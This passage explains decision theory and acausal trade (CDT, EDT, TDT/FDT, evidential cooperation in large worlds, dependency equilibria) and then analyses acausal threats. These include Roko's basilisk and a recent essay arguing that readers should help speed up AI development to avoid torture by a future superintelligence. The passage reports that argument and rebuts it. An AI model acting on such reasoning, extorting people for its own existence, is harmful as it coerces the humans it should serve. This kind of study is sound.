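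Yudkowsky replied that the original theory covers only cases in which the other side responds to an agent's decision, not to how that decision depends on the other side's. He also asked what would happen if the TDT programs adopted a policy of defecting whenever somebody submitted a CDT program. Submitting one would then no longer benefit the person choosing the program, provided she took their policy as fixed. But the programs could equally take her choice as fixed and choose their best response to it, in which case they would keep cooperating and she would keep getting 6. Yudkowsky called this the question of who acts first in timeless negotiations, and left it open.

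## The causal and evidential views of acausal trade

One can have a view about the stargazer and the gardener without accepting Yudkowsky's extra node. The stargazer keeps her field under causal decision theory, but may well give it up under evidential decision theory, for reasons that need not involve computations.

### Why a causal agent keeps her field

Nothing in the stargazer's region affects whether the gardener builds a telescope. Keeping her field is better for her by 1 whether or not he builds one, so she doesn't need to estimate how likely he is to do so. She can admit that he probably reasons as she does and will therefore keep his own field. That is bad luck for both of them, but planting trees would not change his choice.

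Causal theorists sometimes imagine a friend who wants only what is best for the stargazer and can see the gardener's field. Whether the friend sees a telescope or bare desert there, he will hope that the stargazer keeps her own field. It seems odd for her to act against advice that a better-informed friend would give whatever he saw. An evidential theorist can reply that the friend is using information she lacks, and that the friends of agents who keep their fields nearly always see bare desert.

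That reply brings back the complaint that causal agents end up poor. The causal theorist answers that the two kinds of agent face different choices. If agents tend to be paired with others who share their disposition, an agent disposed to give usually has a partner who gives, so she is choosing between 2 and 3, while an agent disposed to keep usually has a partner who keeps, so she is choosing between −1 and 0. The givers end up richer because they start in a better position, even though they then lose 1 by giving. The same reasoning underlies the claim that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality.

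### Two bets on the laws of nature

This defence depends on holding remote facts fixed while the agent considers different acts. But if the laws of nature are deterministic, the laws and the distant past together settle what she will do, and she can't hold both fixed while imagining that she does something else. Adam Elga turned this into a dilemma in *Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2022), and Fusco tries to answer it on behalf of CDT in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023).

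Elga's agent is confident of a deterministic theory, D. In the first bet, raising her hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false. She is confident of D, so it seems she should raise her hand. The second bet concerns H, the claim that the early universe was in a state that, according to D, leads her to raise her hand now. She receives a million dollars if H is true, whatever she does, and a separate thousand if she keeps her hand down. This is Newcomb's problem with the early universe in place of the opaque box, so a causal agent keeps her hand down.

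Elga proves that no single set of probabilities supports both choices. On the supposition that she raises her hand, let *a* be the probability that D and H are both true, and *b* the probability that H is true and D false. On the supposition that she keeps it down, let *d* be the probability that H is true and D false, and *f* the probability that both are false. Two combinations are impossible: she can't keep her hand down if D and H are both true, and she can't raise it if D is true and H false. So raising her hand wins the first bet with probability *a*, and keeping it down wins with probability *d* + *f*. In the second bet, her chance of the million is *a* + *b* if she raises her hand and *d* if she doesn't. If keeping it down is right however small the bonus, *d* must be at least *a* + *b*. Together these give

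*a* > *d* + *f* ≥ *d* ≥ *a* + *b* ≥ *a*

which would make *a* greater than itself.

Fusco accepts the algebra but denies that the agent must use the same probabilities for both bets when she acts. Her model is a well-known story in which Death plans to collect a traveller from either Damascus or Aleppo, following an appointment book that an excellent predictor wrote weeks ago. The traveller starts out 60% sure that the book says Damascus. If survival is worth 10, Aleppo is worth 6 to her and Damascus 4. But as she sets out for Aleppo, she becomes more confident that she is going there, and so more confident that the book says Aleppo, even though she can't affect what it says. The value of going there therefore falls towards zero.

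In other cases the change reinforces the choice. Suppose a predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he expected an agent to stay there tonight, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to travel there. If she begins 75% confident of staying, she values Hoboken at $7.50 and Secaucus at $3.75. On the standard account of such deliberation, developed by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, she leans further towards staying and ends up sure that the $10 is in Hoboken. Suppose instead that the predictor has put $20 in her bank account if he expected her to stay, and that $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. Although she starts with the same probabilities as before, she travels, because travelling pays $5 more whatever the prediction was, and she grows confident on the way that her account holds nothing extra.

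Fusco argues that Elga's agent can do the same. The first prize leads her towards raising her hand and so towards believing H, while the second leads her away from both. If somebody offers her both bets at once, the payoffs add up, and keeping her hand down dominates only if the bonus is larger than the prize in the first bet. Otherwise, CDT does not require her to keep it down. Fusco's version of CDT is more permissive than Skyrms's. It lets an agent choose any act that will look best by causal standards once she is certain she is doing it, so she may also go to Secaucus for the $15.

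The drawback of this reply is that information about prizes now changes what an agent believes about the early universe, because it changes what she believes about her own choice. Fusco calls this a modest exception to the view that beliefs should be independent of desires. The reply does seem to save CDT from contradiction. It also lets a causal agent coordinate with a distant copy in some cases. If two copies are each paid only when they pick the same town, each can settle on a town and expect the other to be there. But in the stargazer's problem, keeping is worth 1 more than giving at every level of confidence, so the stargazer keeps the field however her beliefs about the gardener shift, and she comes to expect nothing from him.

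### A causal agent that can rewrite itself

Suppose a machine runs CDT and can replace its decision procedure at seven o'clock. It expects to play Newcomb's problem twice afterwards. One predictor scanned the machine at 6:59 and has already filled its box or left it empty. The other will scan the machine at 7:01. What should the new procedure be?

The machine rewrites itself to take one box from the second predictor, because doing so will cause that predictor to put in the million. Nothing the machine writes at seven can change what is in the first predictor's box, and taking both boxes from that predictor brings in $1,000 more. The machine therefore writes an exception for predictions made before the rewrite. It does this even if the 6:59 scan was good enough to foresee the rewrite and everything that would follow from it, because CDT does not treat a foreseen rewrite as a reason to give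 up the $1,000.

The successor is usually called *Son of CDT*, which is also the title of a short entry on the reference site Arbital. It behaves like a timeless agent towards anything its new code causally affects, and like a causal agent towards everything else. It will cooperate with a copy made at 7:01 but not with one made at 6:59, even if the earlier copy has carried out the same rewrite.

The machine therefore cannot make deals with the past. If somebody a century ago predicted the machine and did it a favour in the hope of a return, the successor has no more reason to repay the favour than its parent had, because the favour is already done. A benefactor who predicted well would have foreseen this and done nothing. The machine cannot trade with the gardener either, whether he lives earlier, later or at the same time, because no effect of the rewrite will ever reach his region. It can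 still trade with agents who will later examine it or hear about it, which is close to ordinary commitment.

Critics of CDT consider it a serious flaw that the theory recommends its own replacement, and find it even stranger that so much depends on when the machine rewrites itself. A causal theorist can answer that the timing matters because the machine's influence over the new code begins at the rewrite. Whichever side is right, the result undermines the argument that all sufficiently capable agents will end up trading acausally because they benefit from becoming agents that do. By causal standards, they benefit only from links that start after the rewrite, so an agent that begins with CDT and changes only when CDT approves will never trade with the gardener.

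### Correlation without a shared computation

An evidential agent asks more simply how good it would be to learn that she had given up her field. For the stargazer, the answer depends on the probability that the gardener builds given that she plants, and the probability that he builds given that she doesn't. Planting reduces her utility by 1 and a telescope adds 3, so she should plant if the first probability exceeds the second by more than a third. If the two of them choose alike with probability *r*, whichever act she picks, the condition is that *r* is greater than two-thirds.

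The calculation does not include the reason their choices are correlated. They might run the same computation, share an upbringing, or have had their characters shaped by similar pressures. A timeless agent has to decide which of these links still holds when she imagines her own reasoning reaching a different conclusion, and nobody has given a general method for doing that. An evidential agent needs only conditional probabilities, and she already has some, even if they are rough.

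### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

The most developed evidential case for acausal trade is evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. Caspar Oesterheld set out the idea in 2017, and Treutlein (2023) built a formal model of it in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The universe is probably very large, perhaps infinite, so it probably contains a vast number of civilisations that can never affect one another. Some of their members will resemble us closely enough that our decisions are evidence about theirs. Some of those will also want different things from us and care about what happens outside their own region, which makes them our partners in the trade.

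Many weak links can together justify a trade. Suppose there are a million gardeners, and each is one percentage point more likely to build a telescope if the stargazer plants trees. Learning that she had planted would raise the expected number of telescopes by 10,000, worth 30,000 to her, while planting her own field would lose her 1. The expected gain is the same even if the links are not independent of one another. But if they are all-or-nothing, so that she has a 1% chance of being linked to every gardener and is otherwise linked to none, she has a 99% chance of achieving nothing by planting.

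She also has to count the other stargazers. If her choice is evidence about gardeners, it is evidence about agents who share her aims as well, and when they plant trees she loses the telescopes they would have built. In Treutlein's model each agent has a *type*, meaning its values and circumstances, and *p*(*t*′ | *t*) is how likely an agent of type *t* thinks it that any other given agent is of type *t*′. With many agents, one agent's own contribution is negligible, and a compromise benefits type *t* if

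Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) · (gain to *t* when type *t*′ compromises) ≥ *p*(*t* | *t*) · (loss to *t* when its own type compromises)

where the sum runs over all types other than *t*. If everyone is either a stargazer or a gardener, each gardener's compromise is worth 3 to the stargazers and each of their own costs them 1. The trade is then worthwhile for them as long as they think at least a quarter of the others are gardeners. If she were certain that everybody shared her aims, there would be nobody to trade with.

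The model assumes that value adds up across regions, which suits someone who wants as many telescopes as possible but not someone who cares about the average happiness of all beings everywhere. Treutlein also shows how the gains shrink as a partner seems rarer. When two types have equal resources and the value of spending on an aim rises with the square root of the amount, halving one's belief in the other type cuts the gains to roughly a quarter, because each side gives less to a partner it thinks rare and expects less back. The gains fall more slowly with logarithmic returns, where the first units spent on an aim matter even more.

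Writers on the subject often distinguish ECL from acausal trade in a narrower sense, in which agents simulate each other and make their help conditional on what they find. Treutlein thinks humans might manage ECL but that trade by simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems. But he doubts there is a principled line between the two, because working out what a similar but not identical mind will do raises much the same questions as simulating it.

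If ECL is right, it could change what altruists do. Oesterheld gives the example of campaigning for one's own moral values. A campaigner who persists has evidence that people like her elsewhere are campaigning for their own values, and the efforts may cancel out.

### How strangers could settle on terms

The stargazer and the gardener have only one possible deal, but most pairs have many and can't discuss them. In Treutlein's example, adapted from work by Stuart Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's aims is worth 1 to her. Spending *x* units on Bob's aims in one region is worth √(2*x*) to him, so returns diminish within each region. If each spends only on their own aims, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16.

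They can do better by spending equal amounts on Bob in the two regions. If each spends 2.5 on him, he gets 4.47 and Alice still gets 10. If each spends 1.25, he still gets 3.16 and Alice gets 12.5. Every amount in between leaves both better off than they were alone. Alice prefers a lower amount and Bob a higher one.

Oesterheld suggested putting everyone's utility on a common scale, for example by giving each utility function the same variance, and having everyone maximise the sum. Treutlein proves that this has the right form, because cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum to reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without hurting somebody else. But he objects to using a scaling rule to set the weights. If the rule happened to count one unit of Bob's utility as worth three of Alice's, each of them would spend 4.5 on Bob, and Alice would get 6. She would have been better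 off alone, so she would have no reason to take part.

He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. Here that means spending about 1.85 on Bob in each region, which gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.84. The solution follows from a few axioms that agents anywhere might find natural, so it could serve as a Schelling point, an option that people who cannot communicate pick because each expects the others to pick it.

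The product depends on what happens without a deal, but what that means is unclear when nobody makes or rejects an offer. The natural choice is to assume that each agent pursues its own aims. Another is the *threat point*, where each agent does whatever would most improve its bargaining position, including things it would otherwise have no reason to do. Treutlein shows that bargaining from the threat point can leave an agent worse off than if all the agents had ignored each other. He thinks coercion should not matter in ECL, since nobody issues explicit threats, but concedes that it might, for the same reason that bargaining matters there.

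Groups can also break away from the general compromise. Two agents may do better with a private one, and their cooperation may harm a third. The Nash solution does not always prevent this. If values add up across regions, there is a compromise that no group gains by leaving, provided each group expects the outsiders to choose, from the responses that are efficient for themselves, the one that is worst for the group. If the outsiders instead go back to pursuing their own aims, there may be no stable compromise.

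### Objections to cooperating with distant strangers

A human deciding how to spend a career and an alien deciding what to do with a star have very different options, so it is unclear which of the alien's acts corresponds to the human's "cooperate". Defenders of ECL answer that both can make the same abstract commitment, to do what they can for the combined values of everyone whose decisions are linked to theirs. This probably restores some of the symmetry, but most of the work remains, because an agent who has made the commitment still has to find out what those values are.

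Treutlein himself raises a deeper difficulty. Evidential decision theory picks the best act using conditional probabilities that are already given. But to estimate what the gardener will do if she plants, the stargazer has to work out what someone who reasons like her will conclude, while he is trying to work out the same thing about her. She might even influence the answer by committing in advance to how she will respond to his choices. She has therefore made part of the decision by the time she has the probabilities. Treutlein doesn't claim to solve this, saying only that people need some beliefs about other agents anyway and can try to improve them. Max Daniel, who read a draft, called the problem one of his reasons for doubting that ECL has practical implications for humans. It weakens the claim that an evidential agent can simply take the probabilities she needs as given.

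An infinite universe also poses a problem for ECL. It may contain infinitely many telescopes whether or not anybody cooperates, so the gain from cooperating is hard even to state. Defenders reply that the same problem undermines every attempt to add up value across the universe. Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents and thinks it plausible that his conclusions would still hold once the problem is solved. The defenders' reply is less reassuring for ECL than for other theories, because ECL needs the universe to be large.

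Someone who thinks CDT is probably right has a simpler reason to ignore acausal trade. William MacAskill, Aron Vallinder and colleagues proposed a wager in 2021 to challenge this position. They argued that if EDT is correct, her choice is linked to the choices of enormous numbers of other agents, so far more is at stake than if CDT is correct, and even a small credence in EDT should dominate her decision. People who are nearly certain of CDT may reasonably see this as a reductio, since the same reasoning would let any improbable theory dominate their decisions if the stakes under it were large enough.

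### Chewing gum and the tickle reply

The best-known objection to EDT is that it confuses symptoms with reasons. In Yudkowsky's gum case, someone who gives up gum because chewers die more often makes herself less safe in order to look like a person without the gene. A critic can say the stargazer makes the same mistake, because planting trees is a symptom of living in a universe full of cooperative people and does not make anyone else cooperate.

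Eells's tickle defence addresses the chewing-gum problem, since an agent who has noticed her urge to chew should no longer rely on the figures for the whole population. Suppose she concludes from the urge that she has a 90% chance of carrying the gene. If her choice gives her no further evidence about her genes, Yudkowsky's death rates for carriers and non-carriers give her a risk of 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9% if she chews, and 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 11% = 90.2% if she doesn't. So she chews, without needing a causal graph. The defence works as long as the gene affects her choice only through things she can notice beforehand, such as cravings, but fails if the gene also influences her reasoning in ways she can't detect.

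The tickle reply also narrows the scope for acausal trade. Suppose the stargazer and the gardener resemble each other only in temperament. Once she notices that she is generous, she already knows most of what her planting could reveal about him, and the better she knows herself before she chooses, the less her choice adds. But she can't know how her deliberation will come out while she is still deliberating. If his deliberation follows the same course, her choice remains evidence about his even after she has accounted for every inclination. So an evidential agent who uses the tickle reply to justify chewing gum is left mostly with the links a timeless agent would draw, and ECL has fewer partners than the raw correlations suggest.

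Critics also bring up XOR blackmail, in which an evidential agent pays because paying is evidence that a harm has not occurred, even though paying does not prevent it.

### Dependency equilibria

In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation*, Spohn (2003) tried to defend cooperation without giving up causal reasoning. In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently, and each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. The only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect. Spohn drops the independence assumption and defines a *dependency equilibrium* as a joint probability distribution over all players' acts in which each act a player might perform has the highest conditional expected utility available to her.

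For the stargazer and the gardener, a distribution can put nearly all the probability on both giving, a small amount ε on both keeping, and a much smaller amount ε² on each mixed outcome. She then gets about 2 given that she gives, since he almost certainly gives too, and about 0 given that she keeps, since he almost certainly keeps too. Giving is best for her and, by symmetry, for him. As ε approaches zero, the distribution approaches certainty that both give, so both giving is a dependency equilibrium. The ε is necessary because a probability conditional on an act with zero probability is undefined. Both keeping is also a dependency equilibrium, but Spohn points out that joint cooperation is the best such equilibrium for the players in the prisoner's dilemma.

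So far this is evidential reasoning expressed in game theory. A causal theorist will ask why the players' choices are dependent when neither player influences the other. *Dependency Equilibria*, a later paper on what it calls entangled beliefs, answers that the players may believe a common cause influences them both. An obvious objection is that decision theorists normally treat a choice as an intervention, with no causal arrows leading into it, so a common cause couldn't link the two choices.

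Spohn responds by having the agent take what he calls a reflexive point of view, in which she counts her own decision situations, present and future, among the causes of what she does. Her act is then caused by the state of mind from which she decides, and that state can share its origins with a predictor's forecast or another player's choice. Spohn uses this view to defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and drinking the toxin in a puzzle where a rich man will pay you tonight if you now intend to drink something unpleasant tomorrow. None of these cases involves backward causation.

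The state of mind plays the same role as Yudkowsky's middle node, but it is physical, which should make it easier for a causal theorist to accept. It covers twins, copies and predictors who have studied the agent. It is harder to see what physical cause the stargazer shares with a gardener whose region has never had any contact with hers, unless similar conditions in two places can count as one cause.

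Treutlein also extends a theorem of Spohn's to show that any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for everybody is a dependency equilibrium. His preferred bargain between Alice and Bob therefore qualifies, but so does every rival bargain that leaves both better off. A dependency equilibrium describes beliefs under which cooperating would be rational, but doesn't settle whether two particular agents ought to have those beliefs about each other. The three theories give different answers to that question, even given the same physical facts.

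| Would the stargazer give up her field for... | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory | Timeless decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **an exact copy of herself, with the same payoffs?** | No. A successor she designs would, if the copy came after the rewrite. | Yes, because the copy will almost certainly do the same. | Yes, because one output settles both acts. |
| **a similar agent with other aims?** | No, however similar the agent is. | Yes, if giving makes it more than a third likelier that the other gives. | Yes, if the other's act depends closely enough on her reasoning. The theory has no general method for finding out. |
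| **an agent in the past?** | No, and neither would her successor. | Yes, on the same condition, but not once she knows what the other did. | Yes, if the other's act depended on the same reasoning. The date makes no difference. |

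## The argument that acausal threats work

The stargazer and the gardener help each other because each one's actions depend on the other's reasoning. That kind of dependence might also let one agent extort another. People who think acausal threats work argue that anyone who accepts acausal trade has already accepted most of the assumptions that such threats require.

### Alice reads Bob's source code

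A simple version of the argument appears in LessWrong's entry on Roko's basilisk, the best-known example of an acausal threat. Alice lives now, and Bob is a program that will first run many years from now. (They are not the Alice and Bob of Treutlein's bargaining example.) Alice has read Bob's source code and is certain that he will exist one day. She can tell from the code that he will do things she likes if he finds that she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if he finds that she didn't. So she leaves the money, even though Bob can't send her a message.

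The reward makes this partly a trade, so suppose that Bob only punishes. If Alice leaves the money, she loses 10 and Bob gains 10. If Bob carried out the punishment, she would lose 100 and he would lose 1.

| | Bob's policy is to punish a refusal | Bob's policy is to spare her |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice pays** | −10 for her, 10 for him | −10 for her, 10 for him |
| **Alice refuses** | −100 for her, −1 for him | 0 for each |

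If Alice predicts Bob's policy correctly and does what is best for her given that policy, Bob gets 10 with a policy of punishing refusals and nothing with a policy of sparing her. Because Alice gives in to the threat, Bob never has to carry it out, so he loses nothing by adopting the policy of punishing.

Alice would pay even if she followed CDT, because her payment will cause Bob to leave her alone. Only Bob's decision requires unusual reasoning. When he runs, the money is either there or not, and punishing Alice can't put it there, so he needs some reason other than getting the money to follow through.

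Proponents say that reason comes from Alice's model of him. If she models Bob accurately, she is in effect running his code, so the output of one computation determines both her prediction and his later action. If that output had been "spare her", she would have foreseen it and kept her money. So if Bob chooses as though he were setting the output, he chooses "punish". The reasoning is clearest if Bob is an updateless agent, who picks his policy without taking Alice's decision as given. Dai's AI hands over $100 after losing a coin toss for much the same reason.

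### What the argument assumes

The threat works only if all of these premises hold:

1. **Alice expects Bob to exist.** The example makes her certain of it. For any particular future agent, this is contested.
2. **Alice can predict what Bob would do if she refused.** Here she has his source code. Critics doubt that a human could know nearly as much about a real threatener.
3. **Bob can find out what Alice did.** This is plausible if he lives in her future and has good records, but much less so if he lives in another part of the universe.
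4. **Alice's prediction depends on what Bob would really do.** If she would expect punishment in any case, he gains nothing by following through. How far two very different minds can be linked in this way is contested.
5. **Bob acts on that dependence.** Causal decision theorists deny that he should, and nobody knows whether a powerful AI system would.
6. **Alice pays if she predicts punishment.** Many supporters of timeless and updateless theories reply that a rational target would have a policy of refusing, which would leave Bob with no reason to threaten her.

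Bob does not need to be sure that Alice will pay. Let *p* be the probability that she pays if his policy is to punish, and *p*₀ the probability that she pays if his policy is to spare her. If her money is worth *G* to him and punishing her costs him *c*, the threat is worth making when

(*p* − *p*₀) · *G* > (1 − *p*) · *c*

With *G* = 10, *c* = 1 and *p*₀ = 0, Bob gains overall if *p* exceeds 1/11, which it does even if nine targets in ten refuse. Proponents therefore don't think that a few stubborn people would discourage a threatener. But if the people who pay would have paid whatever his real policy was, *p* equals *p*₀, and he gains nothing by punishing anyone.

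The table has two stable outcomes. If Alice takes it as fixed that Bob punishes refusals, her best choice is to pay, and Bob has no reason to change his policy. If Bob takes it as fixed that Alice refuses, his best choice is to spare her, and she has no reason to start paying. Bob comes later, but that doesn't settle which of them has to adapt, because each can reason about the other. Yudkowsky left the same question open when he asked who acts first in timeless negotiations. According to the LessWrong entry, nobody has formally shown that agents following any theory of this family give in to blackmail, or formally defined an equilibrium that is free of it.

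### Why a causal Bob cannot threaten Alice

If Bob follows CDT, he treats Alice's decision as independent of his own. Punishing her would leave him 1 worse off and wouldn't get him the money, so he would spare her. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money. If Bob follows evidential decision theory, he also has no reason to punish her once he has seen that the money isn't there, because punishing her would no longer be evidence that she had paid.

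Rewriting himself would not help a causal Bob threaten Alice. Like the self-rewriting machine, he would see a benefit only in threatening people who decide after the rewrite, and Alice decided long before it.

Most people who dismiss acausal threats start by observing that punishment can't change the past. That objection is sufficient for a causal decision theorist, but not for someone who thinks copies should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In a 2014 comment that LessWrong reproduces, Yudkowsky conceded that most arguments against mutual defection are implicitly arguments against this objection too. He rejects acausal threats against humans for other reasons, mainly that no human knows enough about the threatener.

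### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), his term for a hypothetical procedure that would pursue human goals while allowing for moral progress. Roko argued that such an AI would want people to have built it as early as possible. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival or long-term future) but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, making a good outcome more likely.

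The donors are in Alice's position and the AI is in Bob's. Roko thought the AI would especially target people who had considered this argument, because they had a better chance of simulating its reasoning. Punishing people who had never heard of the idea would achieve nothing, since they couldn't have responded to it. The name "basilisk" comes from the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. The writer David Langford had already used it in a 1988 story for an image that harms whoever sees it.

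Roko's donors know much less than Alice does. They don't have the AI's source code and can't be certain that such an AI will ever exist. Alice's decision also determines whether Bob gets his money, whereas one donor barely affects when anyone builds an AI. Threatening a single donor would therefore gain the AI little, unless it values a tiny improvement in humanity's prospects very highly, as an AI with these goals might.

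As Rob Bensinger explained in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), Roko was arguing that nobody should build an AI that reasons in this way about CEV, because it would harm the people whose values it was supposed to serve. He was not trying to persuade anyone to help the AI. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute where Yudkowsky worked, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. He wanted the institute to replace CEV with a goal that could not lead an AI to punish people who were trying to reduce existential risk.

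Other commenters rejected the argument, mostly because an AI that already existed would have no reason to spend resources on punishment. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the topic for several years. Roko had mentioned that one person at the institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky gave this as one reason for the ban.

Yudkowsky later wrote that he had never thought Roko's scenario was right, but had worried that some unknown variant might work and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. His original comment could easily be read as accepting the scenario, however, since it warned that the post might give superintelligences more of a motive for blackmail.

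A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor of the website RationalWiki wrote that LessWrong's users believed in the basilisk. The ban prevented them from explaining their views on the forum, so RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for years. It described the basilisk as an argument for supporting certain ideas about AI, or even for donating money to them. In 2014 an article in the magazine *Slate* called the basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time and portrayed LessWrong's users as "freaked out" by it.

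Bensinger points out that none of these reports identified anyone who had used Roko's argument to ask for donations. The corrections come from LessWrong, which had a reputation to defend, but Roko's remark about the mob leaves little doubt about his position. It is harder to tell how many readers the idea frightened, because the deletion removed most of the evidence.

### Targets who might be simulations

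Alice and Roko's donors face a threatener in their own future, who can observe what they did and punish them for it. In another version of the threat, the threatener lives in a region that the target can never affect, and it runs detailed simulations of her. Each simulated copy has the target's memories, sees what she sees and faces the same decision. The threatener's policy is to punish any copy that refuses to do what it wants.

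The target knows that this may be happening, but she can't tell from her experience whether she is the original or a copy. Suppose there are nine copies and she thinks she is equally likely to be the original or any one of them. If complying would lower her utility by 10 and the punishment would lower it by 100, refusing lowers her expected utility by 0.9 × 100 = 90, so she complies. A causal agent would do the same if she accepted these probabilities, because a copy that refuses causes its own punishment. The threatener benefits only because the original, in a region the threatener can't reach, reasons as the copies do and therefore also complies.

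This gives the target a reason to fear refusing, but the threatener still needs some version of Bob's reasoning to justify following through. Once a copy has refused, the threatener knows that the original refuses too, and punishing the copy will not change that.

The threatener needs much more knowledge than the target, because it must model her in detail. If a simulated copy of her had noticeably wrong memories or surroundings, it could tell that it was a copy, and if it reasoned differently from her, its decision would be little evidence of hers. The threatener must also build this model without having observed her, perhaps by simulating whole histories and searching them for people who have thought of the threat.

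On this argument, the target needs only a rough idea of the threatener. She has to believe that something runs copies of people like her, know what it wants from them, and expect it to punish those who refuse. Some people who worry about such threats imagine an alien of roughly human intelligence who controls a superintelligent AI. The AI runs the simulations, and the target only has to guess how the alien thinks.

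A rough idea of the threatening agent is probably not enough. With only that, the target may be unable to tell an agent that punishes from one that merely wants its targets to expect punishment, and the second saves the resources that punishing would use. The target's probabilities are also open to dispute, since she may have no good reason to treat every copy in every possible region as equally likely to be her.

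She may also have no idea what the threatener wants. If two equally likely threateners demand opposite things under the same penalty, she faces the same risk whatever she does, so neither gives her a reason to obey. The threateners also lose their reason to punish her, because they had one only if punishment made people like her more likely to comply. This answers the objection, which believers sometimes raise, that she is worse off because she can now expect punishment either way.

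### A recent defence

Most discussion on LessWrong concludes that acausal threats don't work. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post mainly for people distressed by the idea, says that acausal extortion "really just doesn't work on humans". It also suggests that some readers were already anxious and latched onto the idea to justify their anxiety. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, an essay posted there by April 2026, argues against this consensus.

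The essayist drops CEV and considers any future superintelligence whose goals give it a reason to want to exist. Such a system would not need to identify everyone who refused to help. It might search old records for particular people, simulate roughly average human minds that had the relevant thoughts, or simulate whole classes of similar minds.

In the central step of the argument, humans and the AI can both ask whether a future superintelligence would benefit from punishing people who chose not to help create it. To answer, each must imagine the other considering the same question. If both conclude that it would, people help create the AI to avoid punishment. The threat thus makes the AI more likely to exist, which makes the answer correct. The essayist calls such an answer self-validating.

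Reasoning that supports itself in this way is not flawed in principle. If two agents predict each other by simulation, the simulations nest without end. *Acausal normalcy*, an earlier essay on agreements between distant agents, notes that they can avoid this regress if each writes out an argument or formal proof about the other that validates itself. Such proofs need a precise description of both agents, though, and nobody has one for a future superintelligence.

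The more serious problem is that "no" may also be self-confirming. If people ignore the threat, the AI gains nothing by punishing them, so it has no reason to do so. "Yes" and "no" correspond to the two stable outcomes in Alice and Bob's table. The essayist concedes this possibility but favours "yes" because many people remain deeply disturbed by the basilisk despite the arguments against it, and some seem likely to act on their fear.

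This is weak support. The essay has no figures for how many people are disturbed or how many have changed their behavior, and a person can be terrified of a threat without complying. The essayist also allows that an equally large group may have decided not to comply. Even the people who do comply count in the AI's calculation only if they would have acted differently if the AI were not really going to carry out its threat.

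The essayist answers Yudkowsky's point about missing knowledge by arguing that most of a superintelligent mind has no bearing on whether it punishes people, so a human needs to understand only the short argument on which that decision depends. One objection is that the AI might run through the same argument in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignore the result. The essayist replies that an agent that reasons about logical dependence could do this only if the argument was unsound, in which case the human was wrong to accept it. This reply seems to concede a good deal, because it makes the danger depend on whether the argument is sound, which the essay was trying to establish, rather than on how many people find it convincing.

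The essay also takes up several other objections:

- **Punishment is expensive.** The essayist suggests that the AI could punish people only in a randomly chosen fraction of the worlds where it exists. With Alice's numbers, a punishment that costs her 100 would still move her to pay 10 if it followed slightly more than a tenth of refusals, and the threatener would save nearly nine-tenths of the expense.
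- **The threat resembles Pascal's mugging**, a puzzle about a stranger who demands money and promises something astronomically good or bad. One can usually imagine an equally likely possibility that points the other way. The essayist answers that the basilisk is less arbitrary, because people may well build a superintelligence on this planet within decades, and it would probably want to exist.
- **Rival AIs would make conflicting demands.** The essayist expects agents that can influence others acausally to be able to cooperate acausally too, and so to settle their differences.
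- **Advanced agents might share a norm against such threats.** The essayist takes this possibility seriously but fears that the norm might not protect humans, who leave animals out of their own agreements on similar grounds.

The third and fourth replies are in some tension, because rival AIs that are good enough at acausal cooperation to agree on what to demand from humans may also be able to agree not to threaten anyone. The essayist considers both outcomes possible and has no estimate of which is more likely.

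The essay's conclusion goes much further than these replies. The essayist argues that, because none of the objections is decisive, anyone who has already thought about the basilisk in depth should comply by helping to speed up AI development. On this view, even a 0.1% chance that the argument is right would be enough, because nothing matters more than avoiding sufficiently severe torture. But the same reasoning would justify giving in to any threat that nobody had conclusively refuted, if the punishment were bad enough.

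A commenter objected that the essayist focuses on how bad the outcome would be and neglects how likely it is. The commenter suggested that a better way to investigate such threats would be to write a utility-maximising program that concludes something is blackmailing it acausally, then check whether each step of its reasoning is valid. The essay contains no such program, and its basis for choosing between the two self-confirming answers is an impression of how frightened people are.

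## The argument that a rational target ignores threats

Alice and Bob's table has two stable outcomes, and Alice prefers the one in which she refuses and Bob leaves her alone. Many supporters of timeless and functional decision theory think a rational target can bring about this outcome, using the same reasoning that leads the stargazer to plant trees.

The stargazer asks what would follow if she reasoned her way to giving, and finds that she would get a telescope. Alice can likewise ask what would follow if she reasoned her way to refusing. Bob adopts a policy of punishing refusals only because he expects it to make her pay. If he can predict that she would refuse anyway, he would lose 1 by punishing her and gain nothing, so he drops the policy. An agent can therefore consistently accept trades and reject threats, because in both cases she picks the output that works out best for her, given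 that somebody else is predicting it.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a blackmailer who holds information that would incriminate both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it, and publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She predicts the target perfectly, and she starts the program only if she expects the target to pay.

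Causal and evidential agents both pay when the letter arrives, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and blackmails them. Either agent would have paid beforehand for a way to commit to refusing.

Fiona, who follows FDT, refuses to pay without having committed to refusing in advance. She reasons that if her decision function returns "pay" on receiving the letter, the blackmailer will send it and she will lose $1,000, whereas if the function returns "refuse", the blackmailer will never start the program. She prefers the second outcome, so she refuses. The blackmailer foresees this too and doesn't blackmail her.

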